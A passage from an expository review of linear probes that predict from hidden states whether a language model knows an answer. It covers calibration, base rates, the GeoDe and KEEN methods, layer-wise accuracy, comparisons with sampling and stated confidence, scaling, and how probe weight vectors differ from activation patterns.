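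A probe can also lose its calibration when the questions change. Xi and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-14B was very well calibrated on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.015. When they applied it unchanged to the mathematics problems in MATH-500, it still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.864), but its ECE rose to 0.398. The model got 73% of the trivia answers right and 94% of the mathematics answers, and the probe's probabilities still reflected the model's accuracy on trivia.

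Platt scaling can repair some of this by fitting a new slope and offset to the probe's scores on a small labelled sample from the new setting, then applying the sigmoid. Mishra and colleagues found that the raw scores of their medical probes were severely miscalibrated. They fitted Platt scaling on half of their held-out statements and measured the ECE on the other half. A positive slope leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so Platt scaling can't fix a poor ranking.

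To make a decision, a developer also needs a threshold. If the probabilities are calibrated, the developer can calculate it from the value of each outcome. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4, and declining scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8. Alternatively, the developer can raise the threshold until the accepted validation answers reach a target accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch set thresholds this way, though they point out that it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on later questions. Even at the default threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers their probe accepted were correct, compared with 81% of all answers. The probe accepted 76% of the correct answers.

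How useful a threshold is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that are known. Suppose a probe accepts 90% of known items and 10% of unknown ones, and a model knows 10% of the questions it receives. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Known | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Rejected | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only half of the accepted questions are known. If half of all the questions were known, 90% of those accepted by the same probe would be known. At the lower base rate, almost 99% of the rejected questions are unknown, so a system that fetches a document after each rejection would rarely do so needlessly.

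The example is fairly realistic. In English, 10.0% of Aijaz and colleagues' facts counted as known for Gemma-4-12B, and across their five models and two languages, 67% to 93% of facts were unknown. They trained and tested their probes on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and left performance at the real proportions to future work. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.953. The example's probe is slightly better, since accepting 90% of known and 10% of unknown questions corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965 if the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width. With those same curves, a threshold that accepts only half of the known questions would make about 91% of the accepted questions known, but would reject 50 of the 100 questions the model could answer.

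A change in the base rate also makes the probabilities wrong. If the known and unknown items otherwise look like those in training, we can correct the probabilities by adding the change in the base rate's log-odds to b. For example, if the share of known items falls from 50% to 10%, the correction lowers every logit by log 9, or about 2.2. State A's logit then falls from 1.5 to −0.7, and its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.33.

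Rathmayr and colleagues tested probes without such an adjustment and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported answers that the probe flags). At a threshold of 0.5, their best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on a test set where 35% of answers were unsupported. F1 fell to about 0.40 for two models whose answers were unsupported only about 10% of the time.

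A change in wording is another reason to check the threshold. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on medical statements in textbook style and tested them on versions in the style of patients, clinicians or casual internet users. Average AUROC fell by only about 0.10. But AUROC doesn't measure whether the scores shifted overall, so a developer who set the threshold on textbook prose would still have to test it on the other styles.

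### Does distance from the hyperplane measure confidence?

A state far from the hyperplane might be one where the model is confident. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) bases GeoDe on this assumption. GeoDe is a method for training a model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise give a wrong answer.

GeoDe starts with 10,000 TriviaQA questions, which the model answers. An and colleagues label each question by whether the answer was correct, and fit a logistic regression probe with an L2 penalty to the final-layer hidden states. One version uses the hidden state at the last token of the question, and another uses the one at the last token of the model's answer. They then measure how far each of the remaining training questions lies from the probe's hyperplane and keep the farthest 25%. Finally, they fine-tune the model to give the correct answer to questions on the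 positive side and to answer "I don't know" to those on the negative side.

The paper prints the distance as

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

This distance can never be negative, yet the text says that d(x) < 0 means the model believes it can't answer, and the algorithm assigns "I don't know" under that condition. The method only works with the signed distance, (w·x + b)/‖w‖. It uses the absolute value to select the questions and the sign to determine the target.

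For a single probe, the signed distance is the logit divided by a constant, so the 25% of states farthest from the hyperplane are also the 25% whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5, ignoring ties. Distance therefore adds no information beyond the probability. Whether it measures confidence depends on whether the probe is correct more often when its scores are extreme.

An and colleagues sorted TriviaQA questions into ten equal groups by distance from the probe's decision boundary and found that the probe's accuracy rose from the nearest group to the farthest. In the nearest group, its AUROC was below 0.6, close to guessing. They call this region the gray zone and attribute the overlap between known and unknown questions there to noisy labels, such as lucky guesses and correct answers marked wrong because of their format. But a calibrated probe with perfect labels would also do badly there,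 since probabilities near 0.5 mean that known and unknown questions are about equally common. The model may answer some of these questions correctly only part of the time.

The fine-tuning results provide indirect evidence. An and colleagues compare GeoDe with R-Tuning, which labels a random set of questions by whether the model answered correctly, and with Probe-Tuning, which labels them by the probe's prediction but doesn't select them by distance. Their main score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering questions the original model got right and one for declining those it got wrong. All the methods trained on TriviaQA alone, so the other three datasets test whether the models also answer and decline appropriately on data they weren't trained on. These are the scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the versions that read the last question token.

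| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama3-8B, Probe-Tuning | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama3-8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Probe-Tuning | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

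The comparison with Probe-Tuning is the most informative because both methods take their labels from a probe and differ mainly in the selection by distance. GeoDe scored higher in all eight of these comparisons, and in all eight for the version that reads the answer token. But several gains are under two points, and the paper gives no error ranges for them.

An and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on different parts of the distance ranking. On TriviaQA, the model scored 77.6 when trained on the farthest quarter of the questions, 74.6 with a quarter from the middle, and 73.2 with the nearest quarter. The farthest questions were therefore better for training, but the model scored only 4.4 points lower with the most ambiguous ones. Increasing the share of questions kept to 75% lowered the score to 75.4. Keeping only 6.25% lowered it to 68.1, which An and colleagues attribute to too little data.

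A filter that doesn't use hidden states did nearly as well. It keeps only questions that the model gets right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, compared with 77.6 for GeoDe with the question token and 75.6 with the answer token. The advantage of distance may therefore be mostly practical, since measuring it takes one pass per question instead of ten sampled answers.

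GeoDe also lost to R-Tuning in a few cases. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it scored 53.8 on Natural Questions, while R-Tuning scored 54.1. When the researchers supplied a document containing the answer, GeoDe's question-token version scored 61.8, while R-Tuning scored 63.7. In that test, the question-token version cut wrong answers from 28.8% to 9.2% of questions, but correct answers fell from 71.2% to 51.5%, so the model had learned to decline many questions it could have answered. The researchers tested models with up to 8 billion parameters.

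A larger distance from the hyperplane need not mean a better answer. An and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B where the Latin language originated, and the probe gave a probability of 0.605. The probability fell to 0.456 after a passage containing the reference answer, "Italic languages", and rose to 0.721 after a second passage that was related but unhelpful. The state was then more than twice as far from the hyperplane as at the start, but the model answered "River Tiber".

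Unfamiliar inputs also call for caution because the score keeps growing as a state moves along w, whether or not the training set contained anything similar. In the three-coordinate example, the state (15, 0.5, 7) has a logit of 28.5 and a probability of almost 1, even if no training state had a first coordinate above 2. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that correct and incorrect answers separate less clearly when the probe's training data excludes the dataset under test, and that the separation mostly disappears when the training data comes from a different kind of task. Probes trained afresh on each dataset performed well, so the hidden states still contained the information, but the weight vector learned from other data no longer detected it.

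## How accurately do probes separate known from unknown?

On new questions that resemble their training data, linear probes usually reach an AUROC between about 0.73 and 0.95. The choice of questions affects AUROC at least as much as the choice of probe. Studies that leave out facts the model gets right only some of the time report higher values.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

KEEN, the 2024 probe by Gottesman and Geva, has only the name of an entity to work with. The researchers rescale each coordinate of the name's hidden states to run from 0 to 1 across the entities, then average three neighbouring layers into one vector z. The prediction is

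f(z) = sigmoid(θ·z)

where θ is the weight vector. Training minimises the squared difference between f(z) and the share of questions about the entity that the model answered correctly. When the researchers left out the sigmoid, the predictions bunched around 0.5 and missed most of the differences between entities.

The probes were trained on 2,223 entities and tested on 694 others. Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, their predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Wikipedia page views, a measure of popularity, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. So the hidden states contain information about the model's accuracy beyond how popular an entity is.

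A correlation of 0.64 means the predictions account for about 41% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy is measured on only about five questions per entity, so some of the remaining variation is noise, and even an ideal probe could not reach a correlation of 1.

A second version of KEEN uses scores for every token in the vocabulary, computed from the hidden state, instead of the hidden state itself, and does about as well. With only the 50 most influential tokens, the correlation was still 0.48 to 0.64. For Pythia-12B, the tokens that raised the prediction included "Senator" and "Players", while those that lowered it were mostly numbers, abbreviations and word fragments. The probe may have learned partly that Pythia knows a lot about politicians and sports teams, which is useful for prediction but is little help in judging how much Pythia knows about any one politician.

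Gottesman and Geva also tested whether the score follows changes in the model. For each of 20 entities, they fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity, then applied the original probe. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Fine-tuning also made the model worse at questions about other entities, but their scores barely changed. Gottesman and Geva selected 85 entities for which accuracy and score had diverged. Accuracy on these had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49.

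They then copied the subject's hidden states from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers in between. On average, this restored accuracy to within 0.01 of its original level. The fine-tuned model still held the information, but its later layers no longer turned it into correct answers. A developer who wants to predict those answers would therefore need to retest the probe after fine-tuning.

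### Clear known and clear unknown facts

Aijaz and colleagues labelled 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with one question in Arabic and one in English, for five models. They trained probes on three of them. For each model they took 1,250 known and 1,250 unknown facts in each language, and fitted a ridge probe at the last prompt token. These are the AUROCs on held-out facts:

| Model | Probe at its best layer | Popularity alone |
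|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.923 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.890 | 0.57 |

In a control with shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the procedure does not produce high scores from noise. Question length alone gave at most 0.58. With known and unknown questions matched by length, the probe for Gemma-4-31B still reached 0.831, though this is noticeably below 0.890.

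A probe on the hidden states before the first layer also scored about 0.5. It had nothing to predict from, because the last prompt token belongs to the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds every question, and its vector before the first layer is the same for all questions. This control would catch a software error, but it can't rule out that later layers pass simple cues from the question's wording to the probe.

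None of these controls uses the words of the question. A classifier trained only on the text might learn, for example, that questions about countries are easier than questions about the birthplaces of minor poets. The AUROCs show that the hidden states predict the label well, but not how much better they predict it than the text does. The AUROCs also cover only clear cases and leave out the weak facts, which would be harder to classify.

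The researchers' main interest was the cost of labelling. Eight answers to every question took Gemma-4-12B about 39 node-hours, where a node is a machine with eight H100 processors. They compared this with two cheaper procedures:

| Procedure for Gemma-4-12B | Node-hours |
|---|---|
| Eight answers to every question | about 39 |
| One answer to every question, and more where the fact may not be unknown | about 7 |
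| Probe on every question, then four answers for the 12% or so that it flags | about 3 |

The last figure is an estimate that assumes the probe works as well on the full set, including weak facts, as on the clear cases. Labeling took the most compute for the models that reason before answering, roughly 250 to 350 node-hours each, but Aijaz and colleagues did not train probes on them.

Checking a single sampled answer against a reference is a good test for unknown facts. When that answer suggested "unknown", the label from all eight answers agreed 91–97% of the time. Researchers who label a dataset have the references, but a deployed system usually doesn't. A trained probe needs no reference answer, so it can still be useful where this test isn't possible.

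### Known and forgotten facts about one entity

A probe can identify many unknown items because their names are unfamiliar to the model. When the model can recall only some facts about an entity, predicting which ones is harder. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) built 14,648 prompts about football players, films, cities and songs, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". Gemma 2 2B recalled some facts but not others for about half of the 3,669 entities.

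The researchers labelled each fact from the model's probabilities instead of checking its answer. A token of the correct answer counted as known if it was among the model's 500 most probable tokens, and as forgotten if it was in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. Each fact got whichever label was more common among its tokens. This is a loose standard for "known", because a model that ranks the right token 400th will normally give a wrong answer. "Forgotten" may also be inaccurate, since the test doesn't show that the model ever learned the fact.

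Linear probes on the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.896 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.903 for Gemma 2 9B. Probes on the three larger Pythia models scored between 0.84 and 0.86, and the probe on Pythia-70M scored 0.551. At the start of training, a probe on Pythia-1.4B did no better than the baseline, but its accuracy rose quickly early on and then levelled off.

The type of entity explains part of these results. Gemma 2 2B knew 67% of the film facts but only 31% of the player facts. Based on the published counts, labeling every film and city fact known and every player and song fact forgotten would be right 65% of the time. The probe's 82% is clearly better, but its lead over this rule is only about half its lead over the paper's 51% baseline. The kind of fact may also help the probe, because after a prompt that asks for a year, digits are probably among the 500 most probable tokens whether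 or not the model knows the date.

The AUROC fell from 0.896 to about 0.88 when the name was in quotation marks, to 0.871 when the prompt began with an unrelated sentence, and to 0.771 when it began with other facts about the same entity. A probe trained on isolated questions may therefore do worse in a conversation that has already mentioned several facts about a person.

### How accuracy changes through the layers

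Accuracy usually rises through the early layers and levels off around the middle of the network. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, trained probes at each layer of five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They labelled a question known if all five sampled answers scored well against the reference and unknown if all five scored badly. The best accuracy was above 85% in most of their tests. Accuracy rose quickly from the early to the middle layers, and for probes on hidden states, it stayed high through to the output.

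Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found weak results in the early layers and little improvement after the midpoint on TriviaQA, and Aijaz and colleagues saw a similar plateau. The layer where the plateau begins varies, though. Tamoyan and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about layer 5 in Gemma 2 2B but climbed slowly through most of Pythia-12B.

This pattern fits the account of recall in which attention in the middle layers carries facts about the subject to the last token. Before those layers, the last token has little information about whether the model can supply the answer.

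Even so, a probe can score well much earlier. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes at 21 depths in five Qwen2.5 models to predict whether ten sampled answers would agree in meaning, not whether they would be correct. On factual questions from PopQA and SimpleQA, they had usable results for eleven combinations of model and question set. In nine of these, the probe passed an AUROC of 0.65 after 5% of the network, which is the first or second layer.

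Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the words in the question, giving more weight to rarer words. At the depth where the probe first passed 0.65, this classifier matched or beat the probe in nine of the eleven combinations. The early signal may therefore come from the question's topic or wording rather than from any process of recalling the fact.

The probes improved in later layers. At its best depth, the probe beat the word-based classifier in all eleven combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13. This suggests that the middle layers add information beyond the words themselves. These margins are probably a little too large, because each result is the best of 21 depths on about 100 questions.

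### Sampling, token probabilities and stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, use the probabilities it gives to its answer tokens, or sample several answers and check whether they agree. A classifier that reads only the question's text is a further option. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with two of these on TriviaQA. They asked each model for a confidence between 0 and 100%, and trained a text classifier on question embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) from a separate OpenAI model. These are the AUROCs:

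| Model | Stated confidence | Text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.570 | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.643 | 0.807 | 0.758 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.515 | 0.789 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.619 | 0.790 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.826 |

On questions like those in training, the probe beat stated confidence on all six models, but the text classifier, which used a representation of the question rather than the model's hidden states, beat the probe on five. The comparison somewhat favours the text classifier, because it used logistic regression while the probe used the simpler difference of means. On other datasets, apart from the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the probe beat the text classifier in nearly every case. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) likewise finds only a small advantage for a model's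 own hidden states on full sets of factual questions, which suggests that much of what probes detect is how hard a question is for models in general.

Stated confidence can work better after the model has answered. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own TriviaQA answers and asked it to choose a confidence category. The AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer tokens. With the smaller Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports 0.554 for stated confidence, because the model gave the highest rating almost every time. A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.701, and a middle-layer probe on the last answer token reached 0.837. Because that probe reads the answer, its score isn't comparable with those of probes that run before the answer.

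A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, or for a choice between answering and passing. Correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, but in more than a quarter of those cases the model chose to pass when it had the option.

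Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten samples on the same 842 factual and mathematical questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The models were right 28% of the time, and predicting 28% for every question would score 0.202. Stated confidence scored 0.171, the probe 0.152 and sampling 0.147. The probe therefore achieved about 90% of sampling's improvement over that constant prediction, without the model having to generate an answer.

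Token probabilities may be the strongest alternative to probes. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested six confidence measures with three models on PopQA and TriviaQA. The model's confidence in the first token of its answer had the highest AUROC in five of the six model-dataset pairs and was within 0.002 of the best in the other. It matched or beat methods that need ten sampled answers. If the answer starts right after the prompt, the model computes the first token's probabilities at the last prompt token, which most probes also use. Neither Aijaz and colleagues nor Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues include this measure as a baseline, so it is unclear how much their probes would add to it.

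| Method | Extra work for each question | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe before the answer | one inner product | yes |
| First-token confidence | almost none | no |
| Stated confidence | a short extra reply | no |
| Agreement among ten samples | ten answers, then comparisons between them | no |

If the model is going to process the question anyway, the probe and first-token confidence both add almost no computation. The probe has a clearer advantage when nobody needs an answer yet, for example when a developer wants to check thousands of entities for gaps in the model's knowledge. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking their questions about an entity takes about 5 to 27 times as long as running KEEN on its name.

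### Does accuracy fall as models grow?

In the study by Aijaz and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.953 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.890 for the 31-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a larger model's knowledge is harder to read with a linear probe. With 2,500 known and 2,500 unknown facts per model, the standard error of each AUROC is at most about 0.005, so the differences are unlikely to be chance. But of the three models, the smallest is from the Llama family and the other two are from the Gemma family, so only one comparison is between sizes of the same family.

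Other studies give mixed results. The figures below are AUROCs, except for KEEN's, which are correlations.

| Study | Models, smallest first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aijaz and colleagues | Gemma-4 12B, 31B | 0.923, 0.890 |
| Gottesman and Geva | Pythia 6B, 12B | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Gottesman and Geva | LLaMA2 7B, 13B | 0.64, 0.58 |
| Tamoyan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 0.896, 0.903 |
| Tamoyan and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B, 6.9B, 12B | 0.842, 0.857, 0.846 |
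| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.804, 0.826 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, less popular PopQA entities | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 0.935, 0.905, 0.863 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, SimpleQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 0.817, 0.784, 0.853 |

The clearest evidence that larger models can be easier to probe comes from a different task, telling true statements from false ones. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes for this task on 20 models from five families. With a million training examples, the error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 for the 72B version. In the Gemma-4 family, up to the 31B model, each doubling of size cut the error by about 21%. These figures are for a probe that uses every layer and token, but the error of a linear probe on the last token also fell steadily with size.

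These results are compatible with those of Aijaz and colleagues. Wu and Wei gave every model the same statements with the same labels, so larger models had an advantage because they had learned more of the facts. In a known/unknown test, a fact's label changes when the model learns it. The known group made up 17.0% of the English facts for Gemma-4-31B, compared with 10.0% for the 12B model. The larger model had probably only barely learned many of the additional facts, which would make its known group harder to separate from the unknown one.

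Another possible explanation is that larger models usually have longer hidden states, so the same 4,000 training facts have to determine more weights. Wu and Wei give a reason to doubt this, because in their tests the 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best error, while the 72B model needed only 240. To separate the effect of size from the change in labels, researchers would have to test several models from one family on facts that either all or none of them know.

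## What does the weight vector point to?

Researchers often treat a probe's weight vector w as a finding about the model. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains logistic regression probes and saves each weight vector as the "direction" of a behaviour. But the vector that best separates two groups can be almost at right angles to the line along which the groups differ. So a knowledge probe's w is not, in general, the principal direction of the knowledge boundary, and hidden states need not move along w as we go from unknown items to known ones.

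### Why the claim is appealing

The geometry of the probe gives the claim some support. w is perpendicular to the decision hyperplane, and a step of fixed length raises the score most when it follows w. It is tempting to conclude that w is the only direction that affects the score, but every step that is not perpendicular to w changes it. With w = (2, −1, 0), as in the earlier three-coordinate example, a step of (1, 0, 0) raises the score by 2. The cosine between that step and w is 0.89. (The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.)

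The claim also fits the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent concepts as directions in their hidden states. The idea goes back to regularities that researchers found in word vectors. Saurez and colleagues describe two ways researchers now test it. In measurement, a probe extracts a property, and in intervention, researchers move a hidden state along a direction. If each concept had a single direction, both methods would presumably find it.

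However, the direction used to read a concept from a hidden state need not be the direction in which the state moves when the concept changes. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) takes pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and assumes that these differences scatter around one concept direction. Saurez and colleagues' theorem instead starts from the vector that a linear map uses to read the feature. They also show that projecting a state onto a feature's direction detects the feature, but this requires everything else in the hidden state to be roughly perpendicular to that direction. If it isn't, the vector that reads the feature can differ from the direction in which the state moves when the feature changes.

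### Four vectors that can differ

Let μ₁ be the average hidden state of the known items and μ₀ the average for the unknown items. Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of all the states together, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Papers may call any of these four vectors a direction:

- The weight vector w, which gives the best read-out according to the probe's training objective.
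- The difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, which runs from the average unknown item to the average known one.
- The activation pattern, Cov(h)w. Each entry is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so the pattern shows how states change, on average, as the score rises.
- The first principal component, the direction along which the states vary most. Its calculation uses no labels.

In a probe like the one used by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, w equals μ₁ − μ₀ by construction, but the two generally differ in ridge and logistic regression probes.

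The phrase "principal direction" suggests the first principal component, which need not be related to knowledge. In a set of trivia questions, hidden states may vary most with the topic or the form of the question. Some researchers therefore compute principal components from differences between paired examples. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) subtracts the states within each pair, centres the differences and takes the first component. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the paper uses labelled examples to decide which end means "correct". If every difference runs from incorrect to correct, centring removes exactly the difference of means and leaves only how the pairs differ from one another.

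### A worked example with two coordinates

Take a hidden state with two coordinates. Let s be +1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it does not, with equal numbers of each. Let n be some unrelated property of the question, independent of s, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The two coordinates are

h1 = s + 3n
h2 = n

The first coordinate contains the knowledge signal, but n largely drowns it out. The second contains only n. Still, a probe can recover s exactly by subtracting three times the second coordinate from the first:

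h1 − 3h2 = s + 3n − 3n = s

So the perfect weight vector is w = (1, −3). Although h2 alone predicts s no better than chance, it gets three times as much weight as h1 in order to cancel the noise in h1.

The averages are (1, 0) for known items and (−1, 0) for unknown ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which lies along (1, 0). For the activation pattern, we need the covariance matrix. The variance of h1 is 1 + 9 = 10, the variance of h2 is 1, and their covariance is 3. Multiplying by w gives

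Cov(h)w = (10 × 1 + 3 × (−3), 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3)) = (1, 0)

The pattern correctly shows that only the first coordinate changes with knowledge. The first principal component, about (0.96, 0.29), points mostly along (3, 1), the direction in which n moves the state.

To compare the vectors as classifiers, assume that n follows a normal curve and use each vector to score the states:

| Vector | Direction | Cosine with w | AUROC |
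|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | (0.32, −0.95) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Activation pattern | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| First principal component | (0.96, 0.29) | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The weight vector that separates known from unknown items perfectly is about 72 degrees from the vector that describes how the two groups differ, and about 88 degrees from the direction of greatest variation. Knowledge accounts for only 1/11 of the total variance, so a perfect AUROC does not mean that a property has much influence on the hidden states.

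The gap also matters when changing a hidden state. For an unknown item at (−1, 0), the shortest step that raises the score s from −1 to 1 follows w and ends at (−0.8, −0.6). This step also changes n from 0 to −0.6. A step of (2, 0) raises s by the same amount without changing n, but it is about three times as long. Adding w to a hidden state can therefore alter unrelated properties as well.

### The general formula

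Let Σ be the within-class covariance, which measures how states vary around the average of their own group. A good linear score has a large gap between the groups and little spread within them, so w should maximise

(w·(μ₁ − μ₀))² / (w·Σw)

At the maximum, Σw is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀, which gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936. It is the best possible classifier if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. In that case, the weight vector from logistic regression approaches the same direction with more training data.

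In the example above, Σ has no inverse because h1 − 3h2 does not vary within a group. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.01 to each coordinate makes Σ invertible. The within-class variances become 9.01 and 1.01, the covariance stays at 3, and the formula gives w ∝ (1.01, −3), almost the same as before.

Along each axis on which the states within a group vary independently, w equals the difference of means divided by the variance, so w can point in a different direction from the difference of means. In the example, the first axis is (3, 1), with a variance of 10.01, and the second is (1, −3), with a variance of 0.01. The group averages differ by 1.90 along the first axis and by 0.63 along the second. Dividing by the variances gives 0.19 and 63, so w points almost exactly along the second axis. A probe gives heavy weight to any direction in which the groups differ slightly and the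 states within each group hardly vary.

The formula also shows when the vectors coincide:

- w lies along the difference of means if all coordinates have the same within-class variance and are uncorrelated. More generally, this happens when the difference of means lies along one of the independent axes.
- The activation pattern lies along the difference of means whenever w follows the formula above. Cov(h) is Σ plus a term that depends only on μ₁ − μ₀, so Cov(h)w has the same direction as Σw. A penalty on the weights can break this equality.
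- The first principal component lies along the difference of means if the noise is equal in every direction, and comes close to it if the gap between the groups is much larger than the variation within them.

If the knowledge signal in the example were ten times as strong (h1 = 10s + 3n), the first principal component would be very close to (1, 0). The perfect weight vector would still lie along (1, −3), because it must still cancel n.

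### Brain recordings and image classifiers

Neuroscientists encountered this problem before language-model researchers. They trained linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, and often took a large weight as evidence that the brain area under a sensor was involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. In one of their examples, two groups differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, the second has 0.04, and the weighted combination has 0.92.

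Their remedy is the activation pattern. After centring the data, they write each recording as

h = a(w·h) + e

where a is a fixed vector and e is whatever remains, with the condition that e is uncorrelated with the score w·h. Taking the covariance of both sides with the score leaves only one solution:

a = Cov(h)w / variance of the score

Dividing by a single number doesn't change the direction, so this is the activation pattern defined earlier.

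Haufe and colleagues tested whether a classifier's weights match the true signal pattern, using a simulation with 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. They put a signal in two corners and a stronger distractor in two, with one corner containing both. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. An L2 penalty raised this to 0.76, and the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers also gave large weights to the corner that contained only the distractor. These weights were consistent enough across datasets to pass a significance test, so even a stable weight is not evidence of a signal.

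Real recordings from scalp electrodes gave a similar result for five components of the brain's alpha rhythm. For each component, a single electrical source in the brain accounted for the activation pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but the best single source fitted the weights poorly (0.27 to 0.56). However, an activation pattern is only as good as the probe's score, and it includes everything that tends to vary with the signal. In a known/unknown probe, this could include the popularity of the subject.

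Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the method to image classifiers. Researchers there commonly use the weights of a linear classifier as the direction of a concept such as "band-aid". Pahde and colleagues instead fit the hidden states to the labels, which for two groups gives exactly the difference of means. For a reference direction, they added a concept such as a timestamp to some images and measured how each image's hidden state changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this reference than the classifier's weights were. The weights, however, were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

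The alignment test favours the difference of means to some extent, because the reference is also a difference between states. A more independent test checks whether the vector helps to remove an unwanted concept. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to rely on an artificial cue, then trained them further with a penalty for using the chosen direction. When every test image of a skin lesion had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% without correction, at most 37% with classifier weights and 69% with the difference of means. The difference of means had a much smaller advantage over classifier weights in the other networks. The corresponding figures were 51%, 69% and 71% for ResNet50, and 67%, 72% and 73% for a vision transformer. In the bone-age dataset, where the cue was extra brightness, logistic regression weights did slightly better than the difference of means in the transformer.

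### How far apart are the vectors in language models?

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured the gap in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model reason in writing before answering, and stored the hidden state at every token it generated. They copied these states, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the resulting answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't.

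They trained a penalised logistic regression probe for each of 25 tasks, at three late layers of both models, which makes 150 probes. At the layers they report in most detail, the average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. For every probe, they computed the weight vector in the original coordinates, the activation pattern and the difference of means:

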